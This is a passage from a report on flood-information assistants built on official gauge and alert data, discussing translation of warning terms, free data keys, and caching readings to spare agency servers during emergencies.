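A procedure that needs a gauge, a flood stage and an alert service works only where all three exist. USGS gauges cover the United States, and MET Norway's alerts cover Norway. WaterCopilot covers four countries, but only because a research institute and its partners pooled their monitoring data. China's weather agency has released an open-source weather system that combines a language model with official datasets, according to Gulf Times (2026). The software may help developers elsewhere, but they would still need local gauges.

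Official pages are often available in few languages, so an assistant can be most helpful to people who can't read them. WaterCopilot answers in the language of the question, including English, French and Portuguese. Vickneswaran and colleagues warn that accuracy depends entirely on the underlying model and may drop for complex questions.

Sentences written in advance are easier to translate reliably, because the procedure needs only a few dozen and a human translator can check each of them once in every language. The official terms need particular care, since a translation that uses the same word for "watch" and "warning" would hide the difference between a flood that is possible and one that is imminent or under way. The alert's own description is harder to translate reliably because forecasters write a new one each time. The assistant can show a machine translation of it next to the original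 text and label it as a translation.

### Cost and load in an emergency

Data from public services is often free. USGS's *Agent integration guide* describes free keys that require no approval and raise the number of requests a developer may send. Most of the cost is upkeep, because agencies change their services and someone has to notice when a tool stops working.

A heavily used assistant can burden the agency that supplies its data. Mendoza and colleagues count 12 million visits to federal websites that came from ChatGPT in August 2025. USGS asks crawlers to avoid the addresses that run database queries, because a program that follows every link there can trigger a very large number of resource-intensive requests. It welcomes deliberate queries with filters, such as a request for one gauge's latest level.

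Even deliberate queries can add up in a flood. Suppose 100,000 people ask one assistant about 50 gauges within an hour, and each question triggers three requests. That makes 300,000 requests, and a service with a limit might start refusing them when people most need the answers. The operator can avoid this by fetching each gauge's reading and alerts once a minute and sharing the copy among all users:

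*50 gauges × 2 requests × 60 minutes = 6,000 requests per hour*

Flood stages change so rarely that a daily copy is enough. Sharing copies cuts the load by a factor of 50 and makes readings at most a minute older. It also slightly delays new alerts. During the 2025 Guadalupe flood, a one-minute copy would have lacked a new warning at most 2.4% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for a ten-minute copy.

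Sending everyone to the official page instead would mean 100,000 visits to the agency's website, and a page with maps and charts usually takes far more data to deliver than a single record. Such websites can fail under heavy traffic, as the Hawaii emergency agency's appeared to during the tsunami warning. If the service went down, a shared copy would still hold the last reading, and the procedure would automatically change the verdict to "unknown" once that reading passed its age limit.
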